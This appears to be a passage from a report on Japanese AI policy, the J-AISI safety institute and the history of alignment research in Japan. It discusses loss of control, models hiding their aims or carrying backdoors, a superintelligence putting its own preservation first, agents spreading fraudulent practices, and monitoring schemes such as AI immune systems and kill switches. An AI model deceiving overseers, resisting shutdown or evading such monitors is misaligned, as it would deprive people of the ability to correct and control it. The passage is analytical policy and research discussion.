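Goal 3, which includes Waseda's AIREC, aims to create robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, become more intelligent and act alongside people. One of its targets for 2030 is robots that more than 90 per cent of people feel comfortable with. A survey can measure comfort, but people can feel comfortable with an unsafe robot. The goal also makes the weakness of ISO 13482 more serious, because Moonshot researchers want open-ended learning, which is hard to test in advance.

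### The AI Promotion Act and the Basic Plans

Until 2025 Japan relied on soft law, meaning guidelines without penalties. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the policy from ministry guidelines in 2017 and 2019 to the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged several earlier sets in April 2024. The merged guidelines set out voluntary steps for developers, providers and business users of AI to identify and address risks. J-AISI helps the economy ministry keep the guidelines up to date, and version 1.2 came out in March 2026.

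In February 2024 a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party took a stricter approach and proposed a law that would require developers of advanced AI to report to the government. According to CSIS, the party was less worried about harm in Japan than about criticism from abroad if advanced AI caused trouble and Japan had no adequate law.

The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, left this duty out. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. The Act creates a strategic headquarters for AI within the government, requires a national plan, and directs companies to cooperate with official measures. Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then advise or guide the companies involved. The Act sets no fine for ignoring this advice, but companies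 can still face penalties under other laws, such as those on privacy or copyright.

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its draft mentioned crime, misinformation and disinformation, and described dispelling the public's concerns as "crucial", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The plan included measures both to dispel public concern and to reduce danger, which Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) summarises as investigating infringements of rights, strengthening J-AISI and, for the time being, revising the plan every year.

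The first revision came within seven months, and *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* connects it partly to the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), adopted on 14 July, the Cabinet Office focuses mainly on agentic AI, systems that make plans, carry them out, check the results and revise them. It describes risks including unauthorised use of people's faces and voices, excessive dependence on AI, job losses, and uncertainty about who is responsible for an agent's actions. It also warns that an agent could find weaknesses in a computer system, build an attack and improve it without human help.

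The plan describes AI as changing from a tool into "an entity" that can make and carry out decisions for organisations. Three months earlier, the ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) similarly described AI as changing from "a mere tool" into "an actor". This language sounds like JSAI's quasi-member of society, but it describes what AI can do and gives AI no rights or duties. The Cabinet Office still treats humans as accountable for decisions and starts from the 2019 Social Principles.

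Japan's rules for AI robots are less advanced than its plans to sell them. The government published an AI Robotics Strategy on 26 March 2026, and the Cabinet Office wants companies to introduce such robots ahead of the rest of the world. It has also paid for work on their safety. J-AISI is to commission AIST, which helped with ISO 13482, to study the safety of robots that work beside people, draft guidelines and prepare proposals for international standards. Rules for driverless cars are more advanced, because the government has already changed its traffic and vehicle safety laws for them.

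### The Japan AI Safety Institute

J-AISI (2026) says its job is to support the government with research on evaluation and standards, collect knowledge from Japanese companies and universities, and help build an international consensus. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technology organisations take part. The secretariat belongs to a technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

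J-AISI has mostly published practical guides for companies:

- The guide to evaluation explains what to check in an AI system. It has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness.
- The guide to red teaming explains how to attack one's own system in order to find its weaknesses.
- An open-source tool released in September 2025 helps companies run the tests in both guides.
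- A book on incident response, released in January 2026, assumes that accidents will happen and explains how to limit the damage.
- Other guides cover the quality of data and the work of a company's chief AI officer.

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the people and money for technical evaluation, could not build tools or evaluate AI by itself, and had therefore produced only guides for companies. The evaluation tool came from NEC and other contractors, and a dataset that J-AISI supplied to other countries came largely from the National Institute of Informatics.

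J-AISI had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere, while its British counterpart had more than 200. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 gave it ¥380 million, and the next year's provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times as much, to strengthen it. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans for 60 staff within a year and 100 within three, and the prime minister has asked for 200. Hiring may be harder than getting funding. J-AISI complains of civil service pay, a shortage of AI experts, and a complicated structure in which its many partner organisations have different rules for handling information.

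The government planned to borrow 13 new staff from ministries. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three would work on security. Three more would handle administration, one would handle foreign relations, and one would survey how people develop and use AI, including improper uses.

J-AISI also has a commercial purpose. The draft plan gives its aim as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. In April 2026, J-AISI (2026) presented its evaluation work as a way to avoid both "unsafe AI" and "safe but inconvenient AI", which would cost too much and drive users away. Companies are more likely to cooperate with an institute that considers their costs, but an evaluator with this aim may find it awkward to tell a company that its product should not be sold.

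J-AISI partly makes up for its small size through international work. It has taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to share information on evaluating models. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* ("Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes hold first joint technical meeting") that J-AISI held its first technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants.

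### Loss of control, deception and consciousness

Control over AI has appeared in Japanese official documents since at least 2017, when the communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI research that included controllability among their nine principles. The guidelines advised developers to test systems in a closed environment before release, and to consider whether people or other trustworthy AI systems could monitor them, switch them off or disconnect them from networks. The guidelines were voluntary, and the ministry wrote them mainly for international discussion, but they are good evidence that Japanese officials had thought about losing control of AI well before ChatGPT.

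The AI Guidelines for Business also address this risk indirectly, by telling developers of the most advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima AI Process code, whose list of risks includes models that copy themselves or train other models. The second Basic Plan calls for control functions in the design of AI.

The plans for J-AISI are less reassuring. The roadmap runs to fiscal 2028 and shows society starting to use artificial general intelligence in that period. Its examples of what J-AISI should evaluate all involve people misusing AI, through help with making chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. None of them tests whether a system would resist being switched off or pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The same Cabinet Office document lists, among developments abroad, a British and Canadian research fund of about ¥3 billion for keeping AI in line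 with human values.

J-AISI defines AI safety to include reducing physical, psychological and economic risks to society. An uncontrollable system would create such risks, so the institute could work on loss of control without a new mandate. But the definition doesn't mention loss of control, and the institute's small staff will probably start with what the guides already cover.

Discussions of deception usually concern people using AI to deceive other people. J-AISI's evaluation guide covers misinformation and the manipulation of users, and officials have discussed deepfakes and fraud. The Cabinet Office comes closer to the alignment concern when it admits that J-AISI does not check for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer people's beliefs, or backdoors (hidden weaknesses that let someone take over a system). It puts these under national security and cybersecurity, which suggests it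 has hostile developers in mind, but a model could also learn to hide its aims without anyone intending it. Some of the same tests might catch both problems, since both require evaluators to look for behaviour that the model doesn't show in ordinary use.

The Social Principles, J-AISI's definition of safety and the plans for the institute do not address machine consciousness. Japanese researchers have given robot minds much attention, but officials regulate AI by what it does and who is responsible for it. This may be wise while theories of consciousness conflict, but it means that nobody in government has the job of deciding what to do if a robot like Asada's might be in pain.

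### The case for soft law and its limits

Officials can change soft law quickly. They published three versions of the AI Guidelines for Business in about two years. The AI Promotion Act took full effect 19 months after the ruling party's first proposal, and it contains no technical requirements. If lawmakers had written detailed rules for chatbots in 2024, they would already have had to rewrite them for agents.

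Companies may also cooperate more readily with guidance than with regulation. CSIS thinks soft law can work in Japan because most businesses there accept and follow official norms, but it gives no figures for how many follow the AI guidelines. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* cites an association of more than 100 companies that offers tools for checking how well a company governs its AI. This shows interest in AI governance, though companies that assess themselves can rate their own work too favorably.

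CSIS acknowledges that voluntary guidelines often fail to reach small businesses and that malicious actors won't comply with them. The World Economic Forum adds that companies may ignore the principles or interpret them to suit themselves, and that the Act doesn't require anyone to disclose how an AI system works. The Forum recommends standard reporting and certification as a middle way between voluntary effort and strict regulation.

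Extreme risks are harder for the Japanese approach to handle. The second Basic Plan recommends "trying first", learning from mistakes and treating policy as a "perpetual beta", like software that is never finished. A hospital can correct a scheduling system after a bad week, but nobody can undo an irreversible accident, so the rules for one have to exist before anyone has proof that it will happen.

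CSIS says Japan prefers soft law mainly because it is not anxious about future general intelligence, an attitude CSIS links partly to religion and popular culture. But the polls that found people in Japan calm about AI measured attitudes to AI products, not to loss of control. CSIS also gives two reasons that are easier to check, a legal system that makes it difficult to restrict a technology before it has done harm and an economy ministry that has long put innovation first.

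Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, is harsher, saying that existential risk from AI is almost unknown to Japanese politicians and that J-AISI has published no evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) and gives no grants to outside researchers. Koskinen is trying to raise money for groups like AI Safety Tokyo, and so has a reason to describe a gap. But the claim about evaluations matches the Cabinet Office's own assessment. The claim about politicians is an impression that a survey of members of parliament could test.

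The government has since lost some confidence in voluntary measures, and in November 2026 its panel outlined a bill that would impose duties on providers of advanced AI. To enforce those duties, officials would need people who can test a frontier model themselves, but in April J-AISI had neither the staff nor the equipment to do so.

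## How AI alignment reached Japan

Japanese officials wrote about keeping control of AI as early as 2017, but the English-language debate about alignment reached Japan mainly through a small circle of researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence themselves. Most of what is known about how this happened comes from the people involved, many of whom were also looking for recruits or money.

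### Intelligence modelled on the brain

In December 2013 the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, with Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of AIST, held the first open seminar on what they called whole brain architecture. Yamakawa told the business magazine Dentsu-ho that the chairman of the internet company Dwango came to the third session and became interested. Dwango opened an AI laboratory in October 2014 with Yamakawa as director. The non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) followed in August 2015 (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016, *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*).

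WBAI uses the brain's wiring as a rough plan for building AI. Neuroscientists map how the brain's regions connect, and engineers match each region with a machine learning module that does a similar job. For example, an image recognition network can stand in for the visual cortex, and a program that learns from rewards can stand in for the basal ganglia. Engineers can therefore work with hundreds of modules instead of copying billions of neurons. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) argues that following the brain's design narrows the range of designs worth trying, because the brain is known to produce general intelligence.

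Yamakawa also thought a brain-like system would be safer. In a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks (*Full Transcript*), Yamakawa said it would be easier to give such a system human behaviour and values, and that people could still communicate with it after it had surpassed them. An AI that looks after children, for instance, has to understand how a child feels. Yamakawa considered this equivalent to what the institute called value alignment.

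The argument is weaker than it looks, because copying the brain's architecture would not by itself copy good values. All people have much the same architecture, yet some are cruel. A brain-like design might make a system's mistakes easier to recognise, though a coarse copy with a few hundred modules could differ from a person in unexpected ways.

WBAI's other reason was political. It wanted many people to develop the system openly, so that general intelligence would belong to everyone and not to one company. Yamakawa also told Dentsu-ho that Japan must not be left behind in such a valuable field.

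In 2017 WBAI was aiming for general intelligence by about 2030, and Yamakawa expected it to match the intelligence of all humanity within days or months. Yamakawa was already worried about extinction, mostly because technology would give more and more people the power to cause it. Anyone in a small room full of bombs can kill everyone there, which no one could do with a bamboo spear in a large field. Yamakawa suggested calculating a half-life for humanity from the number of people able to cause extinction. If ten million people each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, humanity's chance of survival would halve about every 69 years. With a hundred million people, it would halve about every seven. Yamakawa admitted that the calculation gets much harder once other people try to stop them.

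This is in tension with WBAI's plan for open development. Openness keeps one company from monopolising general intelligence, but it could also give more people destructive power.

### Earlier meetings

Anglophone researchers on existential risk came to Tokyo more than five years before the conference usually taken as the start of alignment in Japan. On 12 October 2017, the University of Tokyo, Kanai's company Araya and two British research centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, held a meeting on making AI beneficial. CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) reports about 100 attendees, more than half of them from Japan and nearby countries. The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* lists technical safety, arms races and the long-term effects of near-term choices among the topics.

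Viktoriya Krakovna, a DeepMind safety researcher who was in Tokyo that week, found Japanese researchers more open than Western ones to discussing human-level AI and consciousness (*Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, 2017). Most were more interested in near-term ethics but were curious about long-term problems. These are one visitor's impressions, but Krakovna had no Japanese project to promote.

In 2018, Koichi Takahashi, a computational biologist at the research institute RIKEN, presented a paper on paths to superintelligence at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's conference. The paper, later posted in English as *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), draws on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Yamakawa and Takahashi therefore knew the English-language debate years before ChatGPT made it famous, but they did not start a large movement.

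### The conference of March 2023

The first Japan AI Alignment Conference took place in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Araya and the London alignment company Conjecture hosted it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, helped pay for it. In their announcement, the hosts said they wanted to illustrate "the AI control problem" to Japanese researchers and to show Western researchers different ideas about safety from Japan.

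The programme gave more time to the first aim. According to the *JAC2023 Agenda*, the opening morning included a conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, about AI safety in the West and Japan, then an introduction to alignment and half an hour on Japanese research. In the afternoon, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, took questions with Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy. The second day was more mixed, and the website of Conjecture and Araya lists talks by Yamakawa on "digital sapience", Kanai on consciousness and intelligence, Rob Long on AI sentience and Richard Ngo on the arguments for misalignment.

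According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the hosts had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. In a survey afterwards, 91 per cent of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they knew more about alignment, and most respondents who described the conference's effect on their thinking expressed urgency and concern. Western participants rated it as less helpful, and one said it had not helped at all. Conjecture does not report how many people answered the survey, and people willing to spend a weekend at the conference were probably already interested in alignment.

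Conjecture acknowledges that the introduction to alignment was too fast and too technical, and that some RIKEN researchers stayed away because RIKEN had its own event that weekend. Everyone spoke English, but not equally well. Participants also discussed at length how the word "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese, a problem that made it harder to understand what a misaligned system would be.

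Conjecture describes Japan as optimistic about technology, then proposes a deeper explanation based on "ontology barriers", or different basic assumptions about what exists. It suggests that "Buddhist- and Shinto-inspired axioms" lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that superintelligence will be conscious and aligned by default. Its evidence is a senior RIKEN researcher's remark that controlling a superintelligence is obviously impossible "but living alongside one seems possible".

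The remark does not support the claim. It doesn't mention consciousness, Buddhism or Shinto, and someone can think coexistence is possible without thinking it will happen by default. On control, the researcher was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Participants may have said other things that supported Conjecture's interpretation, but Conjecture quotes none of them. The hurried introduction could also explain some of the confusion that Conjecture attributed to philosophy.

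Araya, whose founder Kanai studies consciousness, chose the Japanese guests. They were therefore not a representative sample of Japanese AI researchers, and it isn't surprising that they took machine consciousness seriously. Krakovna had noticed a similar openness in 2017, but at events where Kanai was a speaker and an organiser.

Japanese accounts of the conference and its aftermath suggest less of a clash of world views. In April 2023 WIRED's Japanese edition, which had interviewed Kanai, announced that the practice of alignment "from Japan" had begun. It used the language of control, calling alignment a "brake" to apply before humanity perishes. Shoka Kadoi, who had asked on the English-language forum LessWrong how to promote alignment in Japan, came closer to Conjecture's view. Kadoi connected an animist and polytheistic background with the question of how general intelligence and humanity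 could prosper together. But Kadoi was asking how to achieve this, which suggests Kadoi did not assume it would happen anyway.

### The groups that followed

Conjecture reported that participants had started an online discussion group that reached nearly 150 members, that others had begun translating texts, and that Araya had hired at least one full-time alignment researcher. It could not yet tell whether the conversation would grow or stay at "a few bright students and companies".

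ALIGN, the AI Alignment Network, grew out of the same circle. Takahashi chairs it, Kanai co-founded it and Yamakawa is a director. Sources give different dates for its founding. A funding application by the volunteer group AI Safety Tokyo describes ALIGN as founded "in the wake of" the 2023 conference, and ALIGN was active by April 2024, when it helped to run another conference. But Takahashi (2024), *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, a set of slides dated 30 June 2024, gives a founding date that was still in the future, September 2024. This could be a misprint for 2023 or the date of a formal launch. Kadoi describes a symposium celebrating ALIGN's establishment, probably the event that the slides announce for 9 September 2024.

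According to Takahashi's slides, Japan had paid "relatively little attention" to long-term risks and had few alignment researchers. ALIGN had about 100 active volunteers and wanted to make alignment a normal part of Japanese research and policy within eighteen months. It held study groups, ran a contest for scenarios about superintelligence, and in July 2024 planned to start what it called the first introductory alignment course in Japanese.

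One of its technical projects used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, to find out when a language model learns a new structure in its training data. At each training step, the researchers estimated the learning coefficient, which roughly measures the model's effective complexity, and looked for changes. Researchers abroad use the theory for the same purpose, so in this case alignment research took an idea from Japan. *Announcing TAIS 2024* mentions the theory among Japanese specialities that people overseas often overlook.

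AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023, two months before the conference. Its founder, Blaine Rogers, reported 47 study meetings in the first year, with an average of seven people at each and 52 different participants. In a funding application based on this record, Rogers claimed to have been, as far as a little research could show, the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety, although Yamakawa and Takahashi had already worked on it. The mistake suggests that the English-speaking newcomers had little contact with the Japanese researchers.

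AI Safety Tokyo and the company Noeon Research held the Technical AI Safety Conference in Tokyo in April 2024, with 105 people attending in person. Experts received it better than the 2023 conference, with 13 of the 15 speakers who answered a survey saying it was worth their time. But the group's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* reports that only 20 per cent of attendees were native Japanese speakers. Most attendees lived in Japan but were not Japanese nationals. The organisers had advertised in both languages but could not afford interpreters, and they were unsure whether the use of English had kept Japanese people away or whether foreigners in Japan were more interested.

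The conference returned to Tokyo in 2025 and moved to Oxford in 2026. Koskinen, who now directs AI Safety Tokyo, says that Noeon Research was able to pitch it there and that there was not enough funding to keep it in Tokyo.

In August 2026 Koskinen estimated that Japanese safety groups, not counting J-AISI, needed another $2.1 million, enough to hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. That is about $47,000 per person, less than the $60,000 Koskinen says it costs to employ a mid-career researcher, so the plan seems to assume junior staff, part-time work or other income. Koskinen has published the spreadsheet behind the estimate. People Koskinen knows had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and only tiny ones for venue fees had succeeded. About a dozen people had come to Japan, done research for six months and left the field for lack of money. About a year earlier,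 AI Safety Tokyo had said it lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money, though it added that money could buy some time and energy.

Universities provide a more stable base. Tohoku University has a division for alignment and safety research called "Society and AI" in English, though its Japanese name refers to a society in symbiosis with AI. In January, *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026) introduced a new ALIGN chapter on symbiosis, whose council includes academics in AI, neuroscience, philosophy and law from several universities.

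### Five points of comparison

Yamakawa's circle tends to describe general intelligence by how it works, with the human brain as the model, while Anglophone writers more often describe it by what it can do. For example, in a 2024 talk to ALIGN on the state of the field, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a Californian training programme for alignment researchers, used a forecasting site's definition. It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and score well on two benchmarks. A system could do all this without working internally like a person, so meeting the definition is no reason to expect human values. The division isn't strictly national, though. Yamakawa named Britain's DeepMind as having a similar approach to WBAI's, and Takahashi's paper starts from the Anglophone literature.

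In the standard alignment argument, the danger comes from a capable system pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Yamakawa worried in 2017 about the number of people or machines able to destroy humanity, whatever their goals. Perfect alignment with users would not remove this danger, because some users want to do harm. Writing in English, Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute makes much the same point in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, and that people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss the whole risk. Yamakawa also considers loss of control. He said in the 2017 interview that AIs that make their own decisions would increase the risk, and his *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* responds to "the growing risk of uncontrollable advanced AI systems".

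The clearest difference is over consciousness, which plays no part in the standard argument. Kanai thinks something close to consciousness might help with safety. Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist* (2021) quotes his suggestion that people should give AIs metacognition, the ability to observe and report their own internal states, and then ask them about behavior that people can't explain. This would help with honest mistakes, but less with a system that had reason to hide its aims and could give a false report. A system might also report on itself accurately without being conscious. Kanai was also unsure whether people should want conscious AI.

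Conjecture contrasts Japanese interest in machine consciousness with the West, where it says "there is little discussion" of the subject. Its own programme included a talk by Long, an American philosopher who helped to lead the 2023 report on AI consciousness that Kanai co-wrote. English-speaking researchers do discuss AI consciousness, but they focus mostly on the welfare of AI systems and what people might owe them, while Kanai's idea is about how an AI's self-knowledge could help people.

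As for the relationship people should have with machines, WBAI's stated vision is a world where AI "exists in harmony with humanity", and ALIGN's aims also speak of harmony. Takahashi's slides divide alignment into four parts:

- making today's AI follow the intentions of its developers and users, and preventing misuse
- building a harmonious society of people and today's AI
- controlling more capable future AI and aligning it with human values
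- building a harmonious society of people, AI and general intelligence

Kidd's list of priorities for MATS includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations, control, governance and value alignment. Most of these fall under the first and third parts of Takahashi's scheme, so the Japanese scheme is broader than the Anglophone one, but it includes control. Yamakawa has also proposed means of control, suggesting a network kill switch at a government forum in 2017 and asking Kidd in 2024 whether a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. Hope for a friendly superintelligence also exists outside Japan. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, posted on an English-language forum, argues that systems descended from language models will carry human values and tend to cooperate.

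Finally, the proposals differ on who should act. WBAI relies on researchers who build the technology together and in public. ALIGN hopes to connect ministries, universities and companies. Kidd puts more weight on training specialists, who MATS hopes will join AI companies' safety teams or found new organisations. Kidd says the problem might need 90,000 scientists and engineers if it is as hard as the Moon landings. Kidd also wants governments to act, and advised Japan's AI Safety Institute to build coalitions with other countries to slow progress towards general intelligence. No Japanese organisation discussed here proposes anything as restrictive.

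### Explaining the difference

On LessWrong, Yamakawa suggested several reasons why Japan stays passive about existential risk. They include polytheism and friendly robots in anime, *sontaku* (anticipating what superiors want and not contradicting it), a preference for concrete situations over abstract argument, and flexible regulation that puts off long-term measures. Yamakawa also cited doubt that general intelligence is feasible, the size of the risk, the English-language barrier, and other countries' low expectations of Japan. These are an insider's hypotheses, which Yamakawa does not test.

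Some of these explanations fit the record poorly. In 2017 Yamakawa, then chief editor of the Japanese AI society's journal, spoke openly about extinction, yet seven years later Takahashi still found little interest. If deference were the main obstacle, discussion should have spread once senior people started it. Doubt about feasibility is hard to reconcile with the 2016 survey, in which researchers educated in Asia gave shorter forecasts, though not all of them were Japanese. The explanation based on polytheism and anime is as untested here as it is for Japanese attitudes to robots.

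The preference for concrete argument is more promising, because organisers can act on it. Colin Rowat, an economist in Tokyo, recommended a grounded approach to safety in the same discussion. He was struck that nobody he spoke to over a weekend of such conversations had run a system that lives depended on, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Japan has many engineers with that experience, and its work on the safety of care robots shows that they take unlikely accidents seriously. Organisers could present the same risk to one group as an abstract argument and to another as an engineering hazard, then compare the responses.

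Language clearly plays some part. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that a literal translation of "existential risk" might confuse Japanese readers, and the attendance in 2024 suggests that an English-language conference mostly reaches foreigners. But language alone can't explain the gap, because Japanese machine learning researchers regularly read English papers. Yamakawa observed in 2017 that machine translation had made these papers almost completely readable. Language is probably a bigger barrier for politicians, who still lack material in Japanese, according to Koskinen.

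Exposure to safety research may matter more than culture or language. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety research also worried least about catastrophe. The cause could run the other way, since people who worry have more reason to read about it. Still, the result matches the two-day 2023 conference, where most respondents who described its effect on their thinking left more concerned. Beliefs that came from Shinto would presumably not have shifted so quickly. The same paper cites a survey of authors at a leading AI conference in which only about 40 per cent saw more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Most AI researchers outside Japan do not work on alignment either, so comparing Japan's AI profession with Berkeley's alignment community exaggerates the national difference.

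Funding affects how many people hear the argument. In 2024, Kidd alone had $250,000 to give away, and Kidd was one of several donors on a single funding platform, while nearly all the Japanese groups ran on volunteers. Donors may have held back because there were few researchers to support, and researchers left because there were few donors. Funding explains the small size of the field better than it explains the interest in consciousness and symbiosis.

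The structure of the AI industry may explain both. The people who built ALIGN came from neuroscience, computational biology and brain-inspired AI, and would probably have been interested in minds and living systems in any country. Alignment researchers in California live near the companies that build the most capable models and can hope to work for them. Japan has had few such companies, although that may be changing. In a July interview published by archive.tw (2026), one speaker said that Fugu Ultra 1.1, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 on many benchmarks. If proximity to frontier development draws people into alignment, Sakana and its rivals should soon be hiring safety researchers in Tokyo, and some of the people who now leave after six months would have a reason to stay.

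## Japanese proposals for living with AI that cannot be fully controlled

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs ALIGN's symbiosis chapter, thinks that attempts to align or control superintelligence may fail, and wants researchers to work out how people could survive and live well if that happens. His plan addresses extinction, but there is almost no evidence for it. Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist at Kyoto University who sits on the chapter's council, has a mathematical theory of how people and AI systems could come to share concepts. An experiment supports the theory, but it only involved naming circles.

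### Planning for control to fail

In 2024 Yamakawa proposed a research field called post-singularity symbiosis. The "singularity" is the point at which AI overtakes people and begins to dominate the world. Yamakawa's essay *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* argues roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive, because AI is advancing quickly and stopping it would be difficult.
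2. People will probably be unable to control it as they wish.
3. A superintelligence that lasts will try to preserve itself, and may put human welfare second.
4. People can still do things beforehand that make their survival and welfare more likely.
5. Researchers should therefore prepare for a world in which control has failed, as well as trying to prevent that failure.

Yamakawa takes the third premise, instrumental convergence, from Omohundro and Bostrom. His use of it doesn't fit Conjecture's description of Japanese thinkers as expecting superintelligence to be aligned by default.

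Someone who expects control to succeed can still accept the conclusion, because the research is a precaution in case control fails. Yamakawa acknowledges that the research would be unnecessary if superintelligence took more than a century, humanity decided to stop it, or someone found a way to control it.

The fourth premise needs the most support, because it isn't obvious how people could influence something they can't control. Teachers influence what their pupils do as adults without controlling it, but only if early lessons last.

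Yamakawa divides the research into understanding superintelligence, guiding it, and helping people adapt. Researchers could simulate societies of AI agents to see what values develop, or build a brain-like AI to interpret between people and less humanlike AI. They could also design decentralised societies that would survive if one AI system failed. Some proposals are more adversarial, such as preparing a worldwide electromagnetic attack on the superintelligence's hardware or making it believe in kill switches that don't exist. Yamakawa warns that such measures could destroy trust. The bluff would also have to deceive a system much more intelligent than the people attempting it.

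### From a research field to a manifesto

In the earlier and more radical *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo proposed handing leadership to a society of digital life so that life could continue forever. That goal differs from human survival, because digital life could flourish after people had died out.

Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, asked whether a superintelligence might value all sentient beings, whether or not they were useful to it. Yamakawa acknowledges the obvious objection, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) presented the new field as independent of ideology. Yamakawa's essay also says that it shouldn't rely on any one culture and warns that having a Japanese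 author could bias it.

*Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision* then set out a plan for an organisation, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement, that advanced AI systems would trust more than any other human institution. Selected AIs would advise its council. The organisation would audit AI systems and widen or narrow their permissions based on the results, with kill switches as a safeguard.

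On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It calls symbiosis among diverse intelligences "humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future". This is a much stronger claim than the one from 2024, since symbiosis could be worth having as a fallback without being the best route.

Yamakawa would have to show that symbiosis is more likely to work than better control to support the stronger claim. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025) give three reasons to expect control to fail: human supervisors can't keep up with much more capable systems, values fixed in advance go out of date, and nobody knows how to manage the collective behaviour of many AIs. These are real difficulties, but symbiosis would have to cope with them too.

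The manifesto presents symbiosis as drawing on a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions, and contrasts this with Western talk of guardrails and alignment. Its early signatories nevertheless included the American safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, alongside Taniguchi, the mathematician Shunichi Amari and the novelist Satoshi Hase. A columnist in NDTV's *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord* responded to the statement with "Well, kumbaya", but thought Yamakawa had touched on a sensitive subject by taking the dangers seriously.

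Yamakawa launched the ALIGN chapter on 1 January 2026 with the stated purpose of continuing both post-singularity symbiosis and the NAIA plan. On 27 January, supporters held a workshop on machine ethics at a major AI conference in Singapore. The workshop received 23 papers and accepted 11, according to *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026).

### AIs that police other AIs

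Yamakawa described four parts of the plan at a public meeting in Tokyo in July 2025, which the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises:

- Emergent machine ethics would guide AI systems to develop, through their dealings with one another and with people, ethical rules that favour humanity.
- An "AI immune system" would use AIs to monitor and restrain other AIs that cause harm.
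- A mutual-benefit treaty would set up an international framework in which humans and AIs defend each other.
- Resilient human groups, decentralised and trusted by AIs, would help to lead the transition.

The immune system is the most developed part. Its supporters worry about chain reactions among AI agents. For example, one purchasing agent might find that false paperwork speeds up its orders, and thousands of others might copy it before anyone noticed. An immune system would detect the behaviour, isolate the agents responsible and restore normal service. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* says that participants also wanted simple reflexes, such as shutting down a system within ten seconds if it suddenly used abnormal amounts of computing power. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the company bitgrit, described digital credentials that certify who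 made an AI and that nobody has tampered with it. Credentials can't show that the original AI was safe, so bitgrit adds human audits.

This would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. It is also a form of control, although AIs would do much of the controlling.

Saginawa asked how anyone would decide which AIs were deviant in a society with many different beliefs. Yamakawa answered that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. But an AI that rejects coexistence would also reject those rules, so someone would have to enforce them against it, which would mean using the immune system to favor some values over others.

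In the fourth part of the plan, which has the largest consequences, Yamakawa expects government to pass from people to people and AIs together, and then to AIs alone. Friendly AIs might also manage the most destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons. This would address Yamakawa's old worry about the growing number of people able to cause extinction, but it would also leave people with little recourse if the AIs turned out to be less friendly than they seemed.

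### How two agents can agree on a name

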